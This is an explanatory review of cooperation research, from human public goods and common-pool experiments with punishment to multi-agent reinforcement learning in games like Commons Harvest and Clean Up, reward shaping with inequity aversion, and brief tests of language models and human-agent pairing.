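| Groups | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
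| Fixed | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

Among players in fixed groups, 82.5% contributed everything in the last round when they could punish each other, but 53% contributed nothing in the last round when they could not.

Even mild punishment makes free riding unprofitable. If three full contributors each assign one punishment point to a free rider, the free rider's earnings fall from 44 tokens to 30.8, which is less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing fully. This costs each contributor 1 token, though each would prefer the other two to pay. The students punished much more harshly than necessary. In fixed groups, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 points.

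Contributions jumped as soon as the students could punish and dropped as soon as they no longer could. Fehr and Gächter argue that this is difficult to explain with models in which selfish players learn only from past payoffs, because the students had not yet played under the new rules. A Q-learner would have to experience punishment before contributing more, whereas people could work out from the instructions what was likely to happen.

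However, a selfish person who expects punishment would also contribute more, so the jump in contributions is not evidence of kindness. The punishers' behaviour is harder to explain by selfishness, because players still paid to punish in additional sessions where no two people ever met twice, even in the last round. Fehr and Gächter think anger is the immediate cause. When they asked 33 other people to imagine meeting someone who had given 2 tokens while the rest of the group gave between 14 and 18, the average anger rating was 5.7 out of 7.

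Punishment also reduces earnings, and in the first round groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that could not. When membership was fixed, the groups that could punish were ahead by the fourth round and earned about 20% more in the last. When membership changed, they did not get ahead until the ninth round and earned only about 10% more in the last. Punishment therefore pays off mainly when a group stays together long enough for the threat of punishment to replace its use.

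Some of the students in Zurich also punished people who had contributed more than average, and Fehr and Gächter suggest revenge as one possible reason. In *Antisocial Punishment across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran a similar experiment in 16 cities around the world and found that this was common in some of them. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 6 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. Contributions were lower where people punished cooperators more. Such punishment was more common where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of things like tax evasion.

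### Talking about a shared resource

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner had already studied costly punishment in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), using a common-pool resource instead of a public good. Groups of eight repeatedly divided their tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource, whose return per token fell as the group invested more. As Fehr and Gächter point out, the groups kept the same members, did not know when the game would end and could track each member's behaviour, so even selfish players had some reason to cooperate and punish.

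When each player had 25 tokens a round, groups that could neither talk nor punish achieved only 21% of the possible gain from the resource. Groups that could punish but not talk achieved 37%, or 9% after subtracting the fines and the cost of imposing them. Groups that could talk before every round achieved 73% without any punishment. The most successful groups, which talked once and chose to use fines, achieved 93%, or 90% after costs.

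Talking helps people agree on how much each should take. Standard theory predicts that it makes no difference, because promises are not binding and players still earn more by breaking them. A player who is fined learns that another player is unhappy, but not what to do instead, and the right amount to take from a shared resource is much less obvious than the right amount to contribute in a public goods game.

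The problem is even harder when the resource changes while people use it. Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, had groups of five move around a simulated landscape and collect tokens in real time. New tokens grew faster where other tokens remained nearby, so players who cleared an area quickly destroyed its future growth. Players paid tokens to punish one another, but this did not increase the group's total harvest unless they could also communicate. Because punishment used up tokens, it did not improve net earnings on its own.

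Fehr and Gächter's results are limited evidence of how people manage a moving resource. In their game, everyone could see that contributing 20 tokens was the most cooperative choice, so a punished player knew how to respond. When the resource moves, players also have to coordinate where and how fast they harvest.

### How much the rules explain

*Institutions and Cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 2,340 records from prisoner's dilemma and public goods experiments, compares the effects of different rules. It uses an index, K, to measure how strongly the players' interests conflict. For a group, K is each player's gain when everyone cooperates instead of everyone defecting, divided by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs a player can get. In the standard public goods game with a = 0.4, K is (32 − 20) / (44 − 8) = 0.33. With a = 0.8, K is 0.85, so the conflict is much milder.

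People cooperated more when the conflict was milder, when they could communicate and when they could impose sanctions. Communication helped less when the conflict was mild. Sanctions had a larger effect in groups that stayed together, as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. If cooperation would otherwise be 50%, the estimates imply that sanctions would raise it to about 58% when partners change and 63% when they stay the same. Group size had no clear effect.

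Together, the variables in the model explain only about 13% of the variation in cooperation. Studies with different rules may also differ in other ways, but meta-analyses of experiments that changed a single rule gave largely similar results.

The effect of higher returns may depend on whether the game is repeated. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* found that people who decided only once did not contribute significantly more when the return was higher. But in repeated games, Burton-Chellew and West found that a higher return slows the decline in contributions. They attribute this to players taking longer to notice that contributing loses them money, but a higher return also makes it more worthwhile to keep cooperation going.

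### A learned rule for sharing

A group can change how it distributes the resource instead of relying on players to punish one another. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial planner to do this in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*. In each round, the planner divided a common pool among four people, who could keep their share or return some of it. Whatever they returned grew before going back into the pool, so the pool lasted only if people returned enough.

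Training the planner on real people would have taken far too many games, so the researchers first trained neural networks to imitate human players. They then used reinforcement learning to find the allocation rule that gave these simulated players the highest total return, and tested that rule with real people.

The planner sustained the pool better than the simpler rules it was compared with and led to more equal earnings. It was more generous when the pool was large, and it temporarily gave less to people who had returned little. The reduction had to be temporary because someone who receives nothing has nothing to return and so cannot start cooperating again. Unlike the punishment in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the reduction cost the other players nothing, since the withheld resources stayed available to the group.

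The planner's goal was the group's total return and it controlled what everyone received, so it did not face a social dilemma. The researchers studied its behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain to the players, who preferred it to the original planner.

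## Deep-learning agents that share a simulated resource

Cooperating takes no skill in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas a fishing crew that wants to cooperate may do it badly, for example because it cannot see what the other crews are doing. Researchers started training agents in simulated worlds partly to find out how such practical difficulties affect cooperation.

### Cooperation as a property of a policy

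Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, list features of real dilemmas that two-move games leave out. Real dilemmas unfold over time, and the players know only part of what is going on. They can cooperate to varying degrees and respond to what someone else is starting to do. A single step to the left is neither cooperative nor selfish, so these words have to describe a whole policy.

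A sequential social dilemma therefore consists of a game with states, a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting policies. Each player sees only part of the current state, and all the players' actions together determine the rewards and the next state. T, R, P and S now come from playing out whole policies instead of single moves. R, for example, is a player's expected total reward, discounted by δ as before, if both players follow cooperative policies. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one starting state,

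R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

Leibo and colleagues call T > R greed, because a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, and P > S fear, because a player who expects defection does better by defecting too. The prisoner's dilemma has both, Chicken has only greed, and Stag Hunt has only fear. Stag Hunt is named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or catch something smaller alone.

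Researchers have to decide which policies count as cooperative. They usually measure one behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and count policies below a lower threshold as cooperation and those above a higher threshold as defection. Policies between the two count as neither. Whether a simulated world is a social dilemma therefore depends on both its rules and the policies researchers compare.

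### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples worth one point each. An apple reappears after a fixed delay, so the agents cannot use up the supply. They can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, but it can leave the shooter alone with the apples. Leibo and colleagues count frequent firing as defection.

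Each agent is an independent deep Q-learner. Its neural network estimates the value of eight actions (moving in four directions, turning left or right, firing and standing still) from the part of the grid it can see. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the other agent for a long time.

To estimate the payoffs, the researchers took peaceful policies from the mild versions of the game and aggressive ones from the harsh versions, and had them play each other. Most versions that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. An aggressive agent did better than a peaceful one against an aggressive opponent, because two aggressive agents took turns removing each other and each had some time alone with the apples.

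In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Hunting alone counts as defection. The wolves hunted together more when a joint capture paid more and when the rewarded distance was longer. Some learned to meet first and then hunt, while others learned to find the prey and wait for their partner. Depending on the settings, the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt.

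### When defection takes more skill

Leibo and colleagues then changed the learners instead of the games.

| Change to the learners | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
| More stored experience | Less | Less |
| Larger neural network | More | Less |

The first result is the opposite of what happens in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a high δ makes cooperation easier to sustain. In Gathering, an agent gives up time to aim and fire and benefits only later, when it can collect apples undisturbed, so a patient agent has more reason to attack. When apples reappeared faster than one agent could collect them, even patient agents did not learn to attack.

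A deep Q-learner stores recent experience and learns from random samples of it. Agents with ten times as much storage defected less in both games. Leibo and colleagues suggest that these agents learned more about the other agent's behaviour, which helps them dodge the beam and coordinate a hunt.

Network size had opposite effects in the two games because a larger network helped agents learn the harder behaviour, which was defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring the other agent, but has to track it to hit it. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simpler, because a wolf has to track its partner to hunt together.

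This explanation came after the results, and the comparison involved only two network sizes. The explanation also raises doubt about whether the measure captures cooperation, since an agent in Gathering may look cooperative only because it never learned to aim. Still, both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and someone who knew only those payoffs could not have predicted that the same change in network size would have opposite effects.

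### A commons that can run out

Perolat and colleagues gave agents a resource that the agents could destroy. In their Commons Game, which later researchers usually call Commons Harvest, an apple is again worth one point, but how fast it grows back depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
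| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

An agent that clears a patch of apples gains a few points immediately, but nothing grows there again until the game resets after 1,000 steps. A single hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps. An agent that trained alone learned to harvest the apples without exhausting them.

A single agent's score says little about how a group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures, which many later studies use.

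| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | All agents' rewards added together, divided by the number of steps | 0.6 if the group collects 600 apples in 1,000 steps |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality | 1 if all agents collect the same amount |
| Sustainability | Average time step at which agents collect apples | About 500 with a steady harvest, or 250 if the apples run out halfway |
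| Peace | Average number of agents in play | 11.7 if each of 12 agents is out once |

With N agents, where agent i collects Rᵢ apples, equality is

1 − Σ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N × ΣRᵢ),

and the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of agents. Two agents with 30 and 10 apples score 0.75. If one agent takes everything, equality is 1/N.

The groups went through three phases. In the first, which lasted roughly 900 games, the agents wandered about and ate the apples they happened to find. They gained nothing from using the beam and soon stopped. Apples stayed plentiful and the total harvest was close to its peak because the agents had not yet learned to harvest quickly, rather than from any restraint.

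The agents then all became good at finding dense patches of apples, and cleared them faster than the apples could regrow. At the worst point, the apples ran out about 500 steps into the game, and the group collected less than half as many as it had when its members moved at random.

After about 1,500 games, efficiency and sustainability began to recover, eventually rising slightly above their original levels, while peace declined. Agents learned that when apples were scarce, removing a rival with the beam left more for them, and they gradually began to fire it when apples were more plentiful too. With some agents always out of the game, fewer were harvesting at any one time, so the apples could regrow. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the game ended.

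The beam in the Commons Game works differently from the punishment in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, which players could avoid by contributing more. A hit helps the apples recover even if the agent that is hit learns nothing from it, because that agent can't harvest for a while.

Agents also fired the beam more than was good for the group. After 3,000 games, an agent did better with a policy that used the beam, no matter how many others used it, but the group's total harvest was highest when seven agents did not use it.

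### Territory and inequality

In a further experiment, only one of twelve agents could use the beam. It learned to guard a small part of the map, where it kept the apples growing and collected more than the other agents, which exhausted most of the remaining area. An agent that can keep all others out suffers the full effect of its own over-harvesting, so it has the same reason for restraint as an agent playing alone. Perolat and colleagues point out that lobster fishers also defend territories, and that people in a similar laboratory game divided the resource among themselves.

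When all twelve agents could fire, the map's layout affected how equally they shared the apples. On maps with walled regions that had only one entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. If one region was richer than the rest, the other agents never caught up. This early advantage disappeared when the regions had several entrances or no walls.

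### Cooperation that agents fail to find

A test of whether difficulty alone can prevent cooperation would have to keep the rewards fixed and change only how hard it is to cooperate. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) comes close, with eight versions of a stag hunt on a five-by-five grid. Two agents that reach the stag together get 25 points each. An agent that reaches it alone loses a point, and one that reaches a plant gets 2 points. The game ends once both have received a reward. The versions differ in whether the agents and the stag start in fixed or random places, and whether the stag moves towards the nearest agent or at random.

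The agents learned independently using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. In five versions, they learned to hunt together much of the time. In the other three, they almost always settled for the plants, and their combined score rarely exceeded 4 points out of a possible 50.

The payoffs cannot explain this. If the partner hunts with probability p, an agent that can carry out a hunt expects 25p − (1 − p) points from hunting, which is more than the 2 points from foraging when p is above 0.12. Hunts often failed in the three difficult versions, but even with the scores that trained hunters achieved there, hunting was the better choice if the partner hunted at least 20% of the time. Against a partner who is equally likely to hunt or forage, hunting is worth 12 points and foraging 2, so mutual foraging is not the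 risk-dominant outcome by the usual definition, although Yasir and colleagues call it that.

The agents were able to cooperate. When the researchers began training without a reward for plants, the agents learned to hunt, and they kept hunting much of the time after the researchers restored the reward. Without this preparation, training for 12,000 rounds instead of 1,000 made no difference.

A single program that controlled both agents and maximised their total reward also failed in the same three versions, even though it had no conflict of interest. Some of what looks like defection in simulated worlds is therefore a failure to learn how to cooperate.

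It is less clear what makes a version difficult. The stag moved at random in all three versions in which the agents failed, but it also moved at random in a fourth, in which they learned to hunt. The stag's starting place was also random in the fourth version, which made it less predictable than one of the three failed versions, so more randomness does not always mean less cooperation.

### Current algorithms in the commons

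Perolat and colleagues' account of the recovery has become the standard one for Commons Harvest. For example, *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes the same three stages and attributes sustainability to the exclusion of rivals instead of voluntary restraint. But the recovery may depend on the algorithm. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues reproduced it with deep Q-learning in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026), though it took a great deal of training. When they trained agents with PPO, the groups kept over-harvesting, even with longer training and different settings.

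They suggest that this happens because PPO learns only from recent play. Once every agent is greedy, it has only greedy play to learn from, whereas a deep Q-learner can still learn from older experience. They did not test this explanation. Another possible reason is that the 2017 agents still chose actions at random in 10% of steps at the end of training, which may have helped them discover the uses of the beam.

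*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also found severe over-harvesting with PPO. In the main runs, all agents shared one network, but each was rewarded only for the apples it harvested itself. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents rewarded for the whole group's harvest.

| Map | Score, own reward | Score, group reward | Apples left, own reward | Apples left, group reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
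| Open | 67 | 420 | 0.9 | 23.7 |
| Two rooms, one entrance each | 71 | 338 | 1.7 | 17.6 |
| Two rooms, two entrances each | 69 | 342 | 1.4 | 17.8 |

Selfish agents achieved about a fifth of what was possible and hardly benefited from rooms that a single agent could have defended. Apples in this version grow back two to ten times more slowly than in the original, so an early mistake is harder to repair.

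Guo and colleagues also mixed agents from the two kinds of training. They found that an agent did better by holding back if all the others did, but better by over-harvesting if some of the others over-harvested. Commons Harvest thus resembles a stag hunt more than a prisoner's dilemma, at least for these two types of policy. An agent that could learn new ways to exploit restrained partners might still do better by defecting. On the open map, one over-harvester was enough to ruin the result for everyone, because it took the last apple in each patch. On the map with two rooms, one was not enough, because after emptying one room it still had to find its way into the other.

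Over-harvesting also depends on group size. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) gave each PPO agent its own network and trained it alone at first, then added other agents one at a time. Groups of two to four maintained good harvests in all five runs, but harvests collapsed in groups of five to seven. If taking an apple too early reduces the group's later harvest by d apples, and n agents share that loss equally, the agent that takes it gains one apple immediately and loses d/n apples later. The agent therefore gains overall from over-harvesting when n is larger than d.

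These small groups had an advantage because their members had already learned to manage the apples alone. Agents that start together without any training might do worse. Collapses can also happen with only two agents. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) studied two PPO agents that share a single tree of 16 apples and face sudden disruptions, and had to add a collective component to the reward to make collapses less frequent.

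More capable agents do not necessarily manage the commons better. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), agents that could remember earlier observations harvested less in Commons Harvest than agents that could not. Doubling their training to 14 million frames barely changed the results for most of them, and one group ended up fighting with beams. The researchers had added social preferences to these agents' rewards, so selfishness alone cannot explain why they did worse.

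## People and agents in the same river-cleaning game

An agent cooperates in Commons Harvest by harvesting less, but cooperating in Clean Up takes work, and other players get most of the benefit. Clean Up is one of the few simulated worlds in which researchers have compared groups of learning agents with groups of people.

### Apples and a dirty river

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced Clean Up, a public goods game that plays out in space and time. Five players share a grid with an orchard and, some distance away, a river. They earn points only by eating apples. As waste builds up in the river, apples grow more slowly, and above a certain level of pollution they stop growing. Any player can go to the river and remove waste with a cleaning beam, but no apples grow there. Players can also fine one another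 at a small loss to themselves.

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five policy-gradient agents, each rewarded only for the apples it collected, and the groups failed to reach a good outcome. Every game began with the river too dirty for apples to grow, so nobody could earn anything until somebody cleaned it.

Cleaning is hard for a selfish learner to discover because it earns no immediate reward. The apples appear later, in another part of the map, and whoever is in the orchard eats them. Suppose that one step of cleaning leads to one extra apple 100 steps later, and that all five players are equally likely to eat it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the cleaner's expected discounted reward is 0.2 × 0.99^100, or about 0.07 points, compared with a full point for eating an apple now.

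If some agents do learn to clean, the others can do better by staying in the orchard. Guo and colleagues found this incentive to defect in their tests of Clean Up when enough other agents cooperated. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) compared several learning methods over ten runs each, and selfish agents again performed worst.

### An experiment with 120 people

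In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 120 people from University College London's psychology participant pool play Clean Up in 24 groups of five. After tutorials, each group played 14 games of about two minutes. Players received half a penny per point on top of a fixed fee and earned about £31 on average.

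In seven of the games, the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each of the five had recently cleaned. In the other seven, the anonymous condition, all the other players looked alike and people saw only their own bar. Half of the groups started with the identifiable condition and half with the anonymous one.

McKee, Hughes and colleagues had already reported this experiment in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), with the same participants and test statistics. The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence.

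To check that people faced a social dilemma, Hughes and colleagues counted a player as cooperating in a game if the player cleaned for at least 76 steps. The table shows how many apples players ate on average.

| | Other four cooperate | Other four defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 372 | 150 |
| **Player defects** | 466 | 110 |

A player gained by leaving the cleaning to four cooperators, but when the others defected, a player who cleaned ate more apples than one who did not. In the terms used earlier, the game has greed without fear, so it is closer to Chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma. These averages reflect players' own choices, so they do not prove that cleaning more would have helped any particular player. However, the 2018 study had found the same pattern with agents trained to cooperate or defect.

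If a player who cleans alone does better than a player in a group where nobody cleans, then selfish agents that leave the river dirty have failed to learn something that would benefit them, just as the foragers in the stag hunt did.

### A reward for keeping up with the group

For the comparison, the researchers trained 120 agents for each condition, using a policy-gradient method. Each was an independent learner, but its reward was not purely selfish. It was

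r = r_e − α × max(c̄ − c_self, 0) − β × max(c_self − c̄, 0).

Here r_e is what the agent earns in the game, c_self is how much it has recently cleaned, and c̄ is the group's average. The researchers drew α at random between 2.4 and 3.0 for each agent, and β between 0.16 and 0.20. An agent therefore loses reward if it cleans less than the average, and a much smaller amount if it cleans more. The researchers interpret the first penalty as a dislike of having a worse reputation than others, and the second as a dislike of being exploited.

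The measure of recent cleaning goes up by 1 whenever the agent cleans and otherwise shrinks by 3% per step, so the effect of a single cleaning step halves in about 23 steps. Suppose that one agent in a group stands at 4 and the other four at 3, which makes the average 3.2. With α = 2.7 and β = 0.18, the penalties for that step are

- for the agent that cleaned more: 0.18 × (4 − 3.2) = 0.14 points
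- for each agent that cleaned less: 2.7 × (3.2 − 3) = 0.54 points.

The four agents are closer to the average but lose almost four times as much. If one of them eats an apple in that step, it receives 0.46 points instead of 1. It can reduce its penalty by going to the river, which raises the average for everyone else.

The formula doesn't reward cleaning itself, so if nobody cleans, everyone is exactly average and nobody is penalized. The reward works because agents clean by accident early in training, which gives those that clean less than the others an immediate reason to catch up. They no longer have to wait for apples to learn that cleaning is worthwhile. Hughes and colleagues report that by the end of training, the penalties were small compared with the reward from apples, and that agents could still get a positive reward only by eating.

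The agents also received information about how much each visible player had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the researchers added a large amount of noise to this information but kept the reputation reward.

### Effects on cleaning and earnings

After training, the researchers divided each population of agents into 24 groups of five and had each group play seven games without further learning.

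| Group average per game | Anonymous | Identifiable | Change | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, steps spent cleaning | 337 | 396 | +18% | 199.4 |
| People, points | 982 | 1,227 | +25% | 89.4 |
| Agents, steps spent cleaning | 299 | 422 | +41% | 1,090.7 |
| Agents, points | 339 | 604 | +78% | 2,030.3 |

The F statistic compares the difference between the conditions with the variation that this difference does not explain. All four differences are statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

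Both people and agents cleaned more and earned more when they could see who was contributing, but the effect on agents was two to three times as large. On average, anonymous human groups still cleaned 85% as much as identifiable ones and earned 80% as many points, which doesn't support the claim by Hughes and colleagues that anonymity destroys human cooperation in this game.

The totals for people and agents are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed the game to suit human reaction times. People's games lasted 2,000 steps and the agents' games 1,000. The orchard was also more forgiving for people. If F is the share of the river that is polluted, the chance that an apple regrows at each step is

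maximum chance × (H_stop − F) / (H_stop − H_full),

where growth ends at H_stop and is at its maximum at H_full or below. The agents' game used H_stop = 0.32 and H_full = 0, whereas the people's game used 0.6 and 0.3. When 32% of the river is polluted, the agents' orchard produces nothing, but the people's orchard still grows at 93% of its maximum rate. What we can compare is the direction in which each kind of group changed.

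The agents also had far more experience than the people, as each trained for 100 million steps, equivalent to 100,000 games. The human groups' earnings did not change significantly between the first and last game of either condition, so people seem to have cooperated about as well from the start as they did later. However, the tutorials had shown them how to clean and how pollution affects the apples, which selfish agents have to discover for themselves.

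### Taking turns at the river

A group can keep a river clean in several ways. According to *Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024), players who don't coordinate all eat until the apples run out, then all go to clean at once, which is fair but wasteful. If some players specialise in cleaning, the group spends less time walking, but the cleaners earn less. Players who take turns cleaning can share the work more equally and still keep apples growing. The group could also divide the river so that each player looks after one part.

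Hughes and colleagues measured turn-taking from the order in which players entered the river. Each entry scores 0 if the same player made the previous one, 0.25 if one other entry came in between, and so on up to 1 for four or more. The group's score is the average of these, which is 0 if one player makes every entry and 1 if all five rotate.

The territoriality score is based on which spots in the river each player visited. It normally equals 1 divided by the average number of different players who visited a spot, so it is 1 if no two players visited the same spot and 0.2 if all five visited every spot.

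| | Anonymous | Identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking, people | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Turn-taking, agents | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Territoriality, people | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Territoriality, agents | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Both people and agents took turns more and had less separate territories in the identifiable condition, and the researchers conclude that both solved the problem by taking turns. The evidence for this is much better for agents. If chance alone decided which of the five players entered the river next, the average score would be

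0.16 × 0.25 + 0.128 × 0.5 + 0.1024 × 0.75 + 0.4096 × 1 = 0.59.

The identifiable agents are well above this, but the people, at 0.62, are only just above it. People may have shared the work more evenly when others could see their contributions, without taking turns on anything like a regular schedule. The fall in territoriality is also ambiguous, because players who spend more time cleaning will tend to visit more of the same spots.

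Among both people and agents, groups that took turns more also earned more. The researchers estimate that turn-taking accounts for 71 of the 245 points that human groups gained from being identifiable, and 124 of the 265 that agent groups gained. But they did not assign any groups to take turns, so something else, such as greater skill or willingness to help, may have caused both the turn-taking and the higher earnings.

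Taking turns may be easier to learn than keeping to territories. Hughes and colleagues point out that when a cleaner leaves the river, apples soon become scarcer unless someone else takes over. A player in the orchard can learn to treat the cleaner's return as a signal to go and clean. Agents that begin by moving at random are unlikely to stay within five separate areas long enough to discover that territories would work too.

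Some groups have found solutions other than turn-taking. The 2018 study gave agents a dislike of earning more than others, and in those groups two of the five agents did most of the cleaning. Hertz and colleagues cite experiments with a different shared resource in which people who could talk but not punish divided the space into equal regions. Whether people or agents take turns therefore depends on the resource, on what players can do and, for agents, on the reward.

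### What the match can explain

The reputation reward makes agents respond to identifiability in the same direction as people, but this doesn't establish that people responded for the same reason. There is some direct evidence that people cared about their reputation. On a seven-point scale, they rated their concern about what others thought of their cleaning at an average of 4.0 in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one. They gave these ratings after playing both conditions, when the difference between the two was obvious.

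Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms might fit the same results, but think that existing alternatives would not. They argue, for example, that agents that imitate how much others help do not need to know who is helping, so anonymity should not affect them. But the anonymous condition removed both people's identities and the bars that showed how much others were cleaning. A conditional cooperator in the orchard could no longer tell whether the rest of the group was contributing, so might have cleaned less.

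Fines are another possible explanation. People could give up 4 points to take 40 from another player, and it is easier to punish a free rider whom everyone can recognise. Both conditions allowed fines, and the researchers did not test their effect separately. An experiment that showed all five bars without linking them to particular players would help separate the effect of reputation from that of information, and one without fines would show how much punishment matters.

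The agents' results are similarly ambiguous. Agents calculate their reputation reward from the information they receive about others' cleaning, so noise in that information makes the reward less reliable. The anonymous agents may have cooperated less simply because a less reliable reward is harder to learn from.

The experiment also had no purely selfish agents. The anonymous agents, which cleaned for 299 steps, still had a reputation reward, so their results do not show what ordinary independent learners would have done. The evidence that selfish agents fail comes from earlier studies. Unlike those agents, people cooperated even when anonymous, but they started with instructions, experience of other games and whatever social motives they already had. The size of their advantage depends on the setting, since anonymity alone reduced human groups' earnings by a fifth.

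### Language models in Clean Up

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a harder version of Clean Up, without human participants for comparison. Players had to discover which combinations of tools removed which kinds of waste. Five copies of one model played five rounds together on the same map, without talking. The models were not retrained between rounds, but they kept notes on what they had learned.

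With nearly all of the eight models, a shrinking number of copies did most of the cleaning as the rounds went on. The notes help explain this, since some agents decided after a good round to harvest and rely on others to clean. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most and spread the work most widely, but its copies too shared it less over time.

Guo and colleagues then formed teams of five different models. Claude kept cleaning after observing that another agent never did, and earned far less than it had among copies of itself. The models that cleaned least gained most from the mixed team. Together, the five collected more apples than any team of identical models except Claude's. One would expect this in a game with greed but little fear, where one player may keep cleaning because the river would otherwise deteriorate, and the others benefit from leaving the work to that player.

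### People playing with agents

In the 2025 experiment, people played only with people and agents only with agents. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, instead paired 501 people with trained agents in Coins, another simulated social dilemma. Two players of different colours collect coins, each of which matches one player's colour. Every coin gives the collector 1 point, but collecting a coin of the partner's colour takes 2 points away from the partner.

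Two selfish agents trained together learned to collect every coin. About half the coins each agent took belonged to its partner, so each coin added an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 2) = 0 points to their combined score, which stayed near zero throughout training. Agents whose reward also counted the partner's points learned to leave the partner's coins alone.

People preferred the second kind of agent as a partner. Some described selfish agents angrily, and some felt guilty about taking coins from agents that did not retaliate. Among selfish agents, people preferred one that moved at random half the time to one that played well, presumably because a competent selfish partner takes more of their coins.

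In the last of three studies, 301 people each played one game with an agent and then chose whether to play the next game with it or alone. For this study, McKee and colleagues raised all the payoffs so that nobody could lose points. The odds that people would keep the agent as a partner roughly doubled with each additional point they gave it for warmth on a five-point scale. These ratings predicted the choice better than people's scores did.

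Selfish agents could not learn during training that selfishness can drive partners away, because their partners had no way to leave. People who can choose their partners may therefore put selfish agents at a disadvantage that doesn't appear when agents play only with one another.

*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) provides related evidence from a negotiation game, in which people played with an independent learner and four more sophisticated agents. Only one of the five, an agent designed to be fair, earned about as much together with a person as two people earned together.

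## Changing what agents are rewarded for

Designers can build a preference for fairness or reputation into an agent's reward, as with the reputation reward in Clean Up. They can also leave agents selfish but let them give one another rewards, sign contracts, submit to an authority or choose their partners. These methods differ in what agents must know about one another and in how well cooperators do against a selfish newcomer.

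### A dislike of inequality

In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for people who care about fairness as well as money. In a group of N players, player i has the utility

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where r is a player's payoff and both sums run over the other players. The weight α measures how much a player dislikes being behind others, and β how much the player dislikes being ahead. Hughes and colleagues, who gave learning agents these preferences in 2018, informally call them envy and guilt.

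In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 50, R = 40, P = 25 and S = 12, a player who exploits a cooperator ends up 38 points ahead, so guilt lowers the value of that outcome from 50 to 50 − 38β. Cooperating with a cooperator is worth 40, so it becomes the better choice when β is above 10/38, or about 0.26. Guilt doesn't help against a defector, because cooperating is then worth 12 − 38α and defecting is worth 25. Mutual defection therefore remains stable, and envy strengthens it by making cooperation with a defector worth even less.

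The table compares a player with α = 1 and β = 0.5 to one that receives the average of both players' points.

| Outcome for the player | Own points | With envy and guilt | Average of both players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Player defects on a cooperator | 50 | 31 | 31 |
| Player cooperates with a defector | 12 | −26 | 31 |
| Both defect | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Envy and guilt turn the game into a stag hunt, where cooperating gives a higher reward only if the partner is likely enough to cooperate too. With these weights, the probability must be above 0.85. Two learners that start by choosing at random each cooperate only half the time, so they will at first move towards defection unless the guilt weight β exceeds the envy weight α by more than 23/38, or about 0.61. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β for most people, so humanlike preferences would not stop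 such learners from moving towards defection in this game.

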